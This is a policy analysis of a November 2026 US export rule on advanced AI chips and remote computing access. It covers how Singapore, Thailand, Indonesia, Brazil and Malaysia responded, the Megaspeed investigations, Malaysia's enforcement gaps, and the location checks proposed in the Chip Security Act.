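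Under the rule's text, new exports needed licences from 19 November, except for some shipments already in transit, which got up to 30 days. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027. Some early reports described the 90-day period differently. Garekar wrote that the whole rule would begin after 90 days, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that the period applied to companies with pending or ongoing sales.

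The deadline is tight because operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied. BIS reviews these applications case by case, and its general procedures allow up to 90 days for a decision. An operator that applied in December could still be waiting in February.

A data centre that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". That sounds more like losing access to new chips than being fined for using old ones. A data centre that never intended to buy American chips again might therefore decide to keep its Chinese customers. Most operators will probably want newer chips within a few years, so the threat should work on them.

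### Why lawyers contest the treatment of past deployments

Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule were already breaking US law.

The case against BIS starts with its own past statements. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion that concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to US export rules. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. Wiley Rein concludes that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from renting computing power to customers in countries where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. Garekar likewise reports that the region's data centres could legally serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent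 until November.

BIS might reply that a service can be lawful even when the purchase of the chips used to provide it was not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that exports "to" Chinese-headquartered companies abroad require a licence. The November rule describes the same existing requirement as covering exports "for" such companies. Read broadly, "for" could include chips that a Malaysian company bought because Alibaba had already agreed to rent them all. The disagreement may be about this difference in wording, though BIS could also have meant nothing by it.

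The lawyers have the better argument in the case of ordinary cloud companies, which bought chips for many customers and relied on published opinions. BIS also called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not already cover these rentals. BIS has a stronger case where a Chinese company effectively ordered the data centre and a local company only signed for the chips.

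A company that followed the published rules in 2024 may now have to defend what it did then. If BIS punishes such companies, buyers will have less reason to believe that complying with today's US conditions will protect them later.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, raises many of the worries US officials have about Southeast Asia. It separated from a Chinese video game business in 2023 and became a major buyer of Nvidia chips. Garekar reports that it bought billions of dollars' worth and built data centres across Southeast Asia, and that a large one in the Malaysian district of Kota Tinggi was still under construction in October 2026. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

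The number of chips covered by the $12 billion is not public. At roughly $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that sum would pay for about 240,000 chips, nearly seven times the 35,000 that the US government approved for Humain, a Saudi state company. The real number could be well below that if the deals included other equipment or Nvidia had not delivered everything. Still, a little-known company in Singapore could place orders on this scale without a country licence, while Humain had to negotiate for its chips.

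The investigations into Megaspeed began long before BIS issued the rule. The US inquiry started in 2024, and Singapore's police and customs service started theirs in February 2025.

Each allegation against Megaspeed needs different evidence. Diverting chips to China would have broken US export rules. Renting them to Chinese companies from Malaysia was probably lawful before November 2026, as Wiley Rein's account implies. But if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, the company would have needed licences for its purchases since November 2023, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that it had found no reason to think the company was diverting chips, though Nvidia had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion.

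A rack of GB300s reportedly turned up at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said on 30 November that the rack was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). The licence may have been Taiwanese, since US rules did not then require one for most buyers in Malaysia. How the rack got to China is unconfirmed. If the rack was there, it is good evidence that someone diverted its 72 chips, but it does not show who did it or what happened to the rest of Megaspeed's purchases.

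US officials from BIS also inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 to check its goods, documents and compliance, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Such an inspection can establish whether chips are on site that day, but it is much less useful for finding out who rents them, and it cannot stop anyone from moving them later.

Singapore's police investigated Alice Huang over possible false declarations in server purchases, not over espionage. They found insufficient evidence of offences relating to Megaspeed, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information. For this she received a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and a ban on re-entering Singapore. Garekar reports that she is believed to be in China.

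The US government has blacklisted Megaspeed, but it can do so on much less evidence than a criminal court would need. No one has proved that Megaspeed itself sent chips to China, that it was secretly under Chinese control, or that Alice Huang was a spy.

### The reported halt to shipments

A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) cited a report that Dell, Super Micro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. The report did not name Brazil. In early December it was still unclear whether shipments had resumed.

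Some interruption was unavoidable because most buyers in the four countries now needed licences that nobody had applied for. But the rule still allows shipments to American companies. If Nvidia halted those too, it was stricter than BIS required, perhaps while it worked out which customers counted as American.

The halt also makes buyers' behaviour harder to interpret. A Thai or Indonesian company that received no chips in December may have been willing to accept US conditions, and one that turned to a Chinese supplier may only have needed servers quickly.

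### Singapore

In February 2025, well before the rule, Singapore prosecutors charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore's law minister said the transactions were worth about $390 million, and that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers that then went from Singapore to Malaysia. He said the servers might have contained Nvidia chips. Malaysia may not have been their final destination.

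The choice of a fraud charge follows from Singapore's policy of not enforcing other countries' export controls. Selling a restricted American chip is not in itself a crime there. But American server makers ask buyers to promise not to pass equipment to unauthorised users, and a buyer who makes that promise dishonestly and then breaks it may have committed fraud under Singaporean law. Singapore can therefore punish some evasion of US rules without accepting that those rules bind it.

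Singapore's fraud law would not have applied to a Singaporean data centre that openly rented its chips to Tencent before November 2026, because the data centre would have deceived no one. The new rule may bring more cases under that law, because suppliers now have good reason to ask every data centre how much computing power it rents to Chinese companies. A false answer could lead to prosecution in Singapore as well as trouble with BIS.

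Singapore's government responded to the rule within hours. In a joint statement quoted by Garekar, two ministries said they were studying the details, talking to affected companies and exploring with US officials "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' export controls.

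Tham reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered on 17 November to help US authorities check how companies in Singapore use advanced chips. Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls, but he promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that use the country to get around them.

Wong expected some effect on transshipment but thought Singapore could manage it. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported global revenue from chip sales, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there. Companies often place and pay for orders through Singapore offices while the chips go straight to another country. Wong was more concerned about the chips that companies and data centres use inside Singapore.

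On the same day, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology. Ng (2026), in *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, reports that Teo made the same request during her visit to San Francisco. "Trusted access" could mean a list of approved companies like the UAE's, quicker licences or something else, and the phrase does not commit Singapore to any particular kind of monitoring.

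The two governments have also disagreed about enforcement. Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help with its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro, according to Garekar. Super Micro is an American company, so important evidence may be in the United States. Teo said the two countries had agreed to keep communicating about the investigations (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026) and that the Megaspeed investigation was continuing (Stan, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, 2026).

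Singapore accepts US conditions in part. It will help US officials look for violations but has said it will not make US export rules part of its own law. The evidence that it cooperates is fairly good, because it had admitted BIS inspectors and prosecuted suspected offenders before its companies needed licences. However, it had less to lose than some of its neighbours, because few of the chips sold through Singapore stay there and its reputation as a safe place to do business matters more to it than a few data centres with Chinese tenants.

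Singapore has been more willing to use Chinese AI models. In November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, though, as in India, this hedge is limited to software.

### Thailand

It is not yet known whether or how the Thai, Indonesian and Brazilian governments responded to the rule. Thailand and Indonesia may also respond through a proposed common position of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc. For now, the three countries' earlier commitments and business ties are a better guide to what they might accept than the lack of a known response.

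Thailand had more warning of the rule than most countries. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand because officials suspected that chips were being diverted through both. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through the same two countries. Prosecutors did not accuse the Thai government of wrongdoing.

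Thailand's main commitment is in a trade agreement framework it announced with the United States in October 2025. The two governments said they would cooperate on export controls, investment security and tariff evasion. The commitment is about as general as India's. It did not set out how Thai officials would inspect a data centre or respond to a breach, so it is at most acceptance on paper.

Thailand also has large Chinese investments to protect. TikTok said in February 2025 that it would spend $8.8 billion on Thai data centres over five years. The recommender exemption may cover the part of that project that serves videos to users, but it would not cover a data centre where TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, trained large AI models.

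Huawei approached potential customers in Thailand in mid-2025 about buying its Ascend AI chips, Bloomberg reported at the time. It was offering small quantities of an older model and had not completed a sale. The approach is poor evidence that Thai buyers want Huawei's chips, but it does mean that Thai companies refused a US licence would know they could contact Huawei.

The exemption for American companies may weaken any Thai resistance. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have announced data centres or cloud investments in Thailand, and they can keep importing chips without country licences. The government could therefore lose some locally owned projects and still get much of the AI capacity it wants. Thai cloud companies would have more reason to object, since they would be waiting for licences while their American competitors expanded.

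### Indonesia

Indonesia has one of the clearest examples of the business that the new rule is meant to control. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat, a large Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in 32 racks for a data centre in Jakarta. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement appeared to comply with US rules at the time.

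Under the new rule the same arrangement would need a licence several times over the threshold. The chips were GB200s, an earlier version of the GB300, with a TPP of at least 36,000 each:

2,300 × 36,000 ≈ 83,000,000 TPP

That is about seven times the limit. If Indosat is still providing the service, it has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. It would also need a country licence to buy more chips for any customer. US officials would learn more about Indonesian compliance from whether Indosat applies, finds new tenants or keeps serving INF Tech without a licence than from a statement from Jakarta.

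The case also tests BIS's claims about past deployments. A local company owned the chips, they stayed in Indonesia, and the Chinese customer only rented them, which fits the 2009 opinion on cloud computing. But the racks were bought with one Chinese customer in mind, and BIS's argument is strongest in that situation.

Like Thailand, Indonesia has promised to cooperate with the United States on export controls. It made the promise in a joint statement on trade in July 2025, and the two countries signed a full trade agreement on 19 February 2026. A day later the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had given Indonesia much of its reason to negotiate. The November rule gives the United States a new way to put pressure on Indonesia, because Indonesian companies now need licences that only BIS can grant.

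Indonesia joined BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, in January 2025, and Huawei has run cloud data centres in the country since 2022. Those ties would make it easier to buy Chinese computing power, but neither is evidence of a plan to replace Nvidia. Indosat has worked closely with Nvidia and invested heavily in American chips, so it would probably give up one Chinese tenant to keep its supply.

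### Brazil

BIS gave Brazil the same general label as the other four countries, but the reason is less obvious. The analyst Ryan Fedasiuk says the Southeast Asian countries were labelled because they had served as transshipment networks, but that does not explain the inclusion of Brazil, which is far from the region. Brazil's growing Chinese data-centre business may have been a factor.

The largest project is TikTok's data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. In December 2025 the company announced that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) in the site with Brazilian partners. As in Thailand, the recommender exemption could cover TikTok's ordinary operations. The partners would still need a country licence for any advanced chips they imported, so BIS could refuse the licence or attach conditions before the site opened.

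The Brazilian government also has plans for the chips. Its 2024 AI strategy set out 23 billion reais of spending over four years, including a supercomputer meant to be among the five most powerful in the world. If that machine used Nvidia or AMD chips, a public research project would now depend on a US licence. Unlike a private cloud company, the government might find it politically difficult to let American officials inspect its laboratory.

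Brazil had also made fewer promises to the United States. Unlike Thailand and Indonesia, at the end of 2025 it had no trade framework that included a commitment on export controls. Relations had been poor since July of that year, when President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods and linked it to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The United States later removed the extra tariff from some foods, but Brazilian politicians had learned that resisting American pressure could be popular.

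Brazil's handling of an earlier dispute over Huawei may indicate what it would accept. Before Brazil sold licences for 5G mobile networks in 2021, the United States urged it to exclude Huawei. Brazil let commercial operators keep buying from the company but required a separate, more secure network for the federal government. A similar compromise on chips would let some Brazilian data centres accept US conditions for their American equipment while others bought from China, an arrangement much like Saudi Arabia's. Such a split could build on the cloud data centre Huawei already runs in São Paulo.

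## Malaysia: enforcing US chip rules while keeping Chinese investment

The Malaysian government ran into trouble over Chinese AI chips in May 2025, eighteen months before BIS began requiring licences to send American AI chips to Malaysia. The trade ministry has since tried to show US officials that it polices chip exports, while Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has insisted that the country stay open to Chinese investors.

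### The Huawei announcement

On 19 May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched what she called the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. She said Malaysia would be the first to run a class of servers based on Huawei's Ascend AI chips "at national scale", and would deploy 3,000 units by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). The first part of the project was a cloud service run by a Malaysian company, Skyvast. Teo said the service used eight Ascend chips and hosted a DeepSeek model, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*.

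The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser, shared reports of the speech as a reason to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing a week earlier. Teo's office then retracted her remarks about Huawei, Fortune (2025) reported. The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025) reports that on 21 May the trade ministry called the project private, said the government had not "developed, supported or managed" it, and asserted Malaysia's "sovereign right" to set its own policies. The ministry distanced the government from this project without conceding that American officials could block future ones.

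Disowning the project did not cancel it, because it belonged to Skyvast. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reported that the company had set aside $60 million for AI chips, with a target of 3,000 units by the end of 2026:

$60 million ÷ 3,000 units = $20,000 per unit

That price is plausible for one AI chip but far too low for one of Skyvast's servers, which were to hold eight chips each. The 3,000 units were therefore probably chips, and the eight that Teo described would have fitted in a single server. Even the full project would have had less than a tenth as many chips as the US government approved for Humain.

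It is unclear what Skyvast later installed. Kamil (2025), in *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI*, reported on 22 May that nobody had sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. That would fit Teo's account only if the eight chips were on loan or had been sold outside Malaysia.

The episode is weak evidence that Malaysia was hedging, because a minister made a small private project sound like national policy, and one server cannot replace Nvidia's chips. The retreat is a little more informative, because it came within a day of the speech and a week after BIS published guidance on the legal risks of using advanced Chinese chips, though the government gave up very little by withdrawing the speech.

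### The July 2025 permit rule

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia, would need a permit. The requirement took effect immediately and was meant to "close regulatory gaps", according to *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). The announcement came a week after reports that the United States might restrict chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*).

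The legal text is narrower than the announcement. The ministry issued a directive under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that are not on Malaysia's list of controlled items. According to *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, an exporter must notify the ministry at least 30 days before shipping chips that meet the performance thresholds if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone may use them for a "restricted activity". Officials then decide whether the shipment can go ahead and whether it needs a permit.

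The Act defines a restricted activity as work on weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or transactions with people engaged in such work. Rahmat Lim concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect either does not have to notify anyone. If a trader in Penang sold a rack of 72 GB300s to a Shanghai company that wanted to run a chatbot, US officials would call it diversion, but the trader might have nothing to report under the Malaysian directive. The ministry could interpret the directive more broadly, as its announcement implied, though a court would probably give more weight to the Act. A smuggler who did suspect a link to weapons would be unlikely to notify the ministry.

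Where the directive applies, it is a bigger concession than any Singapore has made, since Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the directive's main chip category mirrors the American one, and that a permit application must include a re-export licence from the chip's country of origin. If BIS refused that licence, the exporter could not complete the Malaysian application.

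A company that knowingly breaks the directive can be fined up to 20 million ringgit, about $5 million. That is the price of 100 GB300 chips at roughly $50,000 each, so a large smuggling business could treat the fine as a business expense. Individuals can be sentenced to ten years in prison, which is a stronger deterrent.

The ministry could close the gap by adding the chips to its list of strategic items. Exporters would then need a permit for every shipment, whatever they suspected about its use. The ministry said in July 2025 that it was considering this change. A year later, Malaysia still classed the chips as "unlisted" in a notification to the World Trade Organization (WTO), *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

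The notification lists the control as current, but it is unclear whether the ministry has issued or refused any permit under it, or prosecuted anyone for shipping without one.

### The October 2025 trade agreement

Malaysia made its broadest promise on export controls in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which it signed with the United States in October 2025. In the section on economic and national security, Malaysia promised to cooperate in controlling sensitive technology, align itself with US export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. India and Thailand had promised only general cooperation. Washington could terminate the agreement if Malaysia made an economic deal with another country, such as China, that US officials thought harmful to American interests.

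The agreement does not appear to have come into force. Bernama's *ART Will Only Come Into Force After Malaysia, US Exchange Notices* (2026) reported in early February that both governments still had to confirm in writing that they had finished ratifying it. The US Supreme Court's tariff ruling on 20 February then removed the basis for the agreement. The Star's *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reported that in March Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" and said it was "not on hold".

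A few days after the minister's remark, The Diplomat's *Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal* (2026) cited an American official as saying that Malaysia had not told Washington it was pulling out. But Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* says that Malaysia never ratified the agreement, and a government does not need to withdraw from an agreement that never took effect. Malaysia was therefore probably under no treaty obligation to follow US export controls when BIS issued its rule in November 2026.

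### Replies to the November 2026 rule

In his first public response, on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Johari said that data centres should follow the US requirements because the chips were strategic assets. He also said the rule would help investors by giving them "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once it had official details from Washington. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government was still asking US officials how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties.

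He was much more guarded about smuggling. He said Malaysia had not received evidence that any data centre tenant had re-exported chips in breach of US rules, and he wanted names and shipping manifests before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. His deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament the next day that Malaysian authorities would investigate re-exports themselves, under Malaysian law. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) links to an earlier report that the police had been looking into alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025. Nineteen months is a long time to investigate without announcing a result, though the evidence may be spread across several countries.

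The ministry acted more quickly on 24 November, after the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. It said the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, which promotes and approves investment, would tell every data centre operator about the listing. The authority would advise operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services.

Some accounts made this sound firmer than it was. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reported that Malaysia had "ordered" operators to stay away from the companies and that three of the seven were registered in Malaysia. According to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), the ministry used the word "advise" and said that only two, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, were Malaysian. The third is an Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed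 that the US government had listed under Malaysia.

Data-centre operators probably take some account of advice from the authority that approves data centres. The advice also goes a little further than the blacklist, which does not generally stop a Malaysian landlord from renting space to the seven companies. Tan cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian company. If YTL ended that arrangement, it would be giving up income to follow the advice, which would be better evidence of compliance than any of the ministry's statements.

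### Malaysia's missing records

On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States to name the companies importing Nvidia and other advanced AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026). His ministry wanted to enter the names in its own registry and check whether the equipment later left the country.

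The gap exists because most Malaysian companies needed no licence to import the chips until 19 November, and the July 2025 directive covers only chips leaving or passing through Malaysia. Customs declarations are not much help because the usual tariff codes group AI servers with other computers, so an official could see billions of ringgit of equipment arriving without knowing which shipments contained Nvidia chips.

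US officials may not have a complete list either, since they received no licence applications for most earlier purchases. Nvidia and the server makers probably have better records. BIS will learn more from the new licences and the reports on shipments to American companies, but US confidentiality rules may limit what it can share.

A good registry would help the Malaysian government catch diversion. If an importer had registered 1,000 chips and inspectors could find only 928, they would know that a rack of 72 was missing and whom to ask. The registry would be much less useful against remote access, because the importer's name does not show who is renting the chips. To track that, Malaysia would need lists of tenants and their ultimate owners.

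Johari's request is decent evidence that his ministry is willing to enforce some of the US rules. A government that wanted to protect smugglers would be better off not knowing who the importers were, because a list would take away its excuse for doing nothing. His question to parliament, "How do they expect us to enforce", was also a fair complaint, since the United States expected Malaysia to police the rules on three days' notice.

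The missing records only partly explain Malaysia's limited enforcement. The government approved all 117 projects and could ask each operator to declare its chips and tenants. Only 55 were operating in November, few enough for officials to visit. Tan's article notes that officials had already made routine visits to data centres that Speedmatrix occupied. The ministry could also put the chips on the strategic items list without American information. The government may be reluctant to take these steps because each would impose paperwork on an industry it wants to attract. As of early December, Malaysia had accepted the rule but done little to enforce it.

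### What Anwar accepted and refused

Anwar told parliament on the same day as Johari's request that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. It would not accept the same restriction on companies from other countries, or any condition that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold," he said. He had told this to President Trump at a recent meeting in Manila, and also to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

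Anwar was describing chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the BIS rule is about chips arriving at Malaysian data centres. So although his remarks sound like partial acceptance with a clearly stated limit, they don't directly address the rule.

| Activity | Anwar on 1 December | November 2026 BIS rule |
|---|---|---|
| American companies export chips made in Malaysia | Accepts that they go only to the United States | No such condition |
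| Chinese companies make chips in Malaysia for their own markets | Rejects a ban | No such ban |
| A Malaysian company imports advanced Nvidia chips | Expressed concern but set no terms | Needs a licence |
| A Malaysian data centre rents computing power to Chinese companies | Set no terms | Needs a licence above 12,000,000 TPP |

So Anwar accepted one condition and rejected another, but the rule contains neither. He set no terms for the two activities that now need licences.

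Anwar may have been talking about a different negotiation. Greer handles trade, not chip licences, and Anwar said his account showed where "the negotiations with the US currently stand". He also called the condition on American companies "subject to the existing agreements", without saying which ones. Even as a trade demand, the condition is hard to believe as Anwar described it. American companies package and test chips in Malaysia for customers around the world, and they would object strongly to losing those in Europe and Japan. Perhaps the real proposal covers only some chips, or Anwar simplified it for parliament.

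He may also have conflated chip manufacturing with data centres. On 6 December he told Johari and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, to ask chip manufacturers about the effect of the US restrictions, because "tens of thousands of workers" could suffer. Those jobs are mostly in factories, and BIS kept an exception for companies that manufacture the chips. A finished data centre employs far fewer people. The rule could still hurt Malaysian factories that build servers if they cannot get the chips, so it was reasonable to ask manufacturers.

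The speech was politically useful whichever explanation is right. Anwar could sound firm about sovereignty by rejecting something the rule does not require, while his trade minister told data centres to comply with what it does require. The speech is therefore better evidence of what Malaysia would refuse if US officials asked for more, such as a ban on Chinese factories, than of resistance to the rule itself.

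### What Malaysia could lose

Data centres have become a large part of Malaysia's plans for economic growth. The industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, AsiaOne reported. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the government approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, or 35 per cent of all the investment it approved. Malaysia has more than half of the data centre capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's main growth markets, according to the research firm DC Byte, cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*.

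The 117 approved projects could together draw up to 23,500 megawatts, almost five times the planned capacity of the UAE's AI campus. However, many are unfinished, and not all will hold AI chips.

The investment figures help explain why Anwar does not want to choose. The United States was the largest foreign investor in the same nine months, with about 60 billion ringgit across all industries. China and Singapore followed with around 38 billion each, and some of the Singaporean money could come from companies with Chinese owners or customers. Anwar also put Malaysia's exports to the United States at 100 billion ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). The News International put the semiconductor trade alone at 233 billion ringgit. These trade figures conflict unless they cover different periods or count trade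 differently.

Chinese customers matter more to the data centres than China's share of investment would suggest. A Shanghai-based source who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that some operators had probably reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, with half of the capacity meant for Chinese clients. In a 100-megawatt data centre full of GB300s, at the 2.9 kilowatts per chip used earlier, the Chinese half would come to:

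50 megawatts ÷ 2.9 kilowatts ≈ 17,000 chips

17,000 × 60,000 ≈ 1 billion TPP

That is about 85 times the level at which the operator would need a licence. It would have to obtain the licence, replace nearly all of its Chinese clients or go without new American chips.

The same source thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one anonymous person's guess about the whole region, not only Malaysia. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, was less gloomy, saying investors had become choosier but had not left. He said projects with mainly Chinese customers, or no clear way to comply with US rules, could struggle to get funding. Other people in the industry expected less trouble for data centres that already had a wide range of customers. Many of those customers run shopping sites and social media, and the rule's exemption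 for recommender systems could cover part of that work.

Tan's point about funding means banks may enforce the rule before the Malaysian government does. A lender can ask a developer for its tenant list and refuse the loan if most of the tenants are Chinese, so it doesn't need a registry of chips.

Keeping Chinese data centre customers would also do little to protect Malaysia if it lost access to American chips. Chinese companies rented computing power in Johor largely because it gave them access to Nvidia chips they could not buy at home. Without those chips, many would have little reason to stay. Anwar could keep his promise to let Chinese companies invest and Malaysia could still lose much of their business, unless they were willing to bring Chinese chips with them. The Skyvast project is the only sign in this period that anyone in Malaysia planned to install Chinese chips in quantity,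 and its 3,000 chips would not fill one large data centre.

### Critics at home and the ASEAN proposal

Malaysian critics of the government have disagreed with one another, but many objected to the October 2025 trade agreement because they thought it conceded too much to the United States. They called it rushed and lopsided and saw the termination clause as a threat to sovereignty, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026). Griffith University notes that even Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, the minister who negotiated it, admitted before leaving office that it was uneven. After this criticism, the government has good reason to describe compliance as a matter for private companies, as Anwar and Johari both did in different ways.

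Businesses, by contrast, want more help complying with the November rule, since objecting on sovereignty grounds would not get them a licence. *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026), published the day the rule took effect, reported that industry leaders and economists had asked for clearer guidance on the licences and aid for affected companies.

Anwar has responded to both groups by looking for allies. On 6 December he said Malaysia was talking to several members of ASEAN about a common position on the restrictions. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reported that he had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and that the two countries had begun discussing a joint response. He also hoped to discuss it with President Prabowo Subianto of Indonesia, whose visit was not yet confirmed. He argued that a common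 position "strengthens our arguments when dealing with other countries".

He did not say what the position would be, and agreement may be hard to reach. ASEAN decides by consensus, but the rule names only four of its members. The others have less reason to risk goodwill in Washington over the problem, and some might gain if data centre investors left Johor. Singapore and Malaysia also want slightly different things. Singapore, where few of the chips stay, could be satisfied with a list of trusted companies. Malaysia would also need a solution for operators that have built or planned their business around Chinese tenants, because such a list would probably exclude many of them.

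Singapore has also been negotiating for itself. If it got its own arrangement first, Malaysia would lose its most useful partner.

The four countries could agree more easily on procedure. They could jointly ask for longer deadlines, faster licence decisions and access to the importer records that Johari wants. They have little time, because the comment period closes in January, shortly after Singapore takes over as ASEAN's chair.

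## Location checks built into chips: the Chip Security Act and buyers' reactions

Malaysia's trade minister wants a list of chip importers so his officials can check whether the chips later leave the country. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create a similar check on advanced AI chips in every foreign country, possibly through location reporting built into the chips.

### What the bill would require

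Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the introduction of the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. As introduced, the Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip.

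A later version is much less strict. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June for the House's annual defence bill, gives Commerce a year and lets it choose or combine the methods below, or approve others.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Someone counts the chips at the buyer's site from time to time | Chips can leave between visits |
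| Attestation | A company that Commerce trusts certifies that all the chips are accounted for | The certificate may be false or careless |
| Location signal | The chip exchanges messages with a trusted server, which times the replies | A smuggler may disconnect the chip or steal its digital key |

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. American operators would probably find it easiest to comply, as they do under the November 2026 rule, because the attestation method requires a US-headquartered company to control the chips. Microsoft could attest for its chips in Singapore, while Singtel might have to admit auditors or send location signals. Commerce could also accept certificates from other companies it considers reliable, but the wording doesn't make clear whether those companies would still need an American operator.

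This version would not necessarily build anything new into the chip. The amendment bars reading the Act as requiring physical changes to hardware, an off switch, or geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. The check could run in software or in firmware, the low-level code that controls a device, so a buyer might be able to remove it. That would be much less intrusive than a permanent check in the hardware. But these limits apply only to what the Act itself would require. BIS would keep its other powers, so a cautious buyer could still worry that an off switch might come later.

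Some buyers may object more to the record-keeping than to the signal. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and "current end-user", and require anyone involved in selling, guarding or distributing the chip to supply the information. The amendment does not define "end-user". If the term covers companies that rent chips over a network, a data centre might have to hand over its customer list.

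Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that the version a House committee passed in March was too weak. Inspections were optional and only had to be "periodic", so an operator might have time to hide evidence before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound, and the June text has the same wording. Surprise visits would catch more smuggling, but host governments would find them harder to accept.

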